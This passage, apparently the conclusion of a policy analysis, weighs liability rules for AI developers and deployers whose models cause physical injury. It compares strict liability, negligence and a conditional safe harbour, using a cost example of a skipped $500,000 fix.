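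For physical injury, strict liability with a reduction for the user's fault seems the best fit for developers that host their own models, because they control the safeguards, see the attacks and can spread the cost across millions of users. Negligence suits small deployers better. A safe harbour would do least harm if it protected a well-tested developer from punitive damages and fines but still required it to compensate the people it injured. If legislators want it to cover compensation too, they could end the protection when a developer fails to act within a month of learning of a new weakness. In the example, a developer that skipped the $500,000 fix would then face $2 million in claims.
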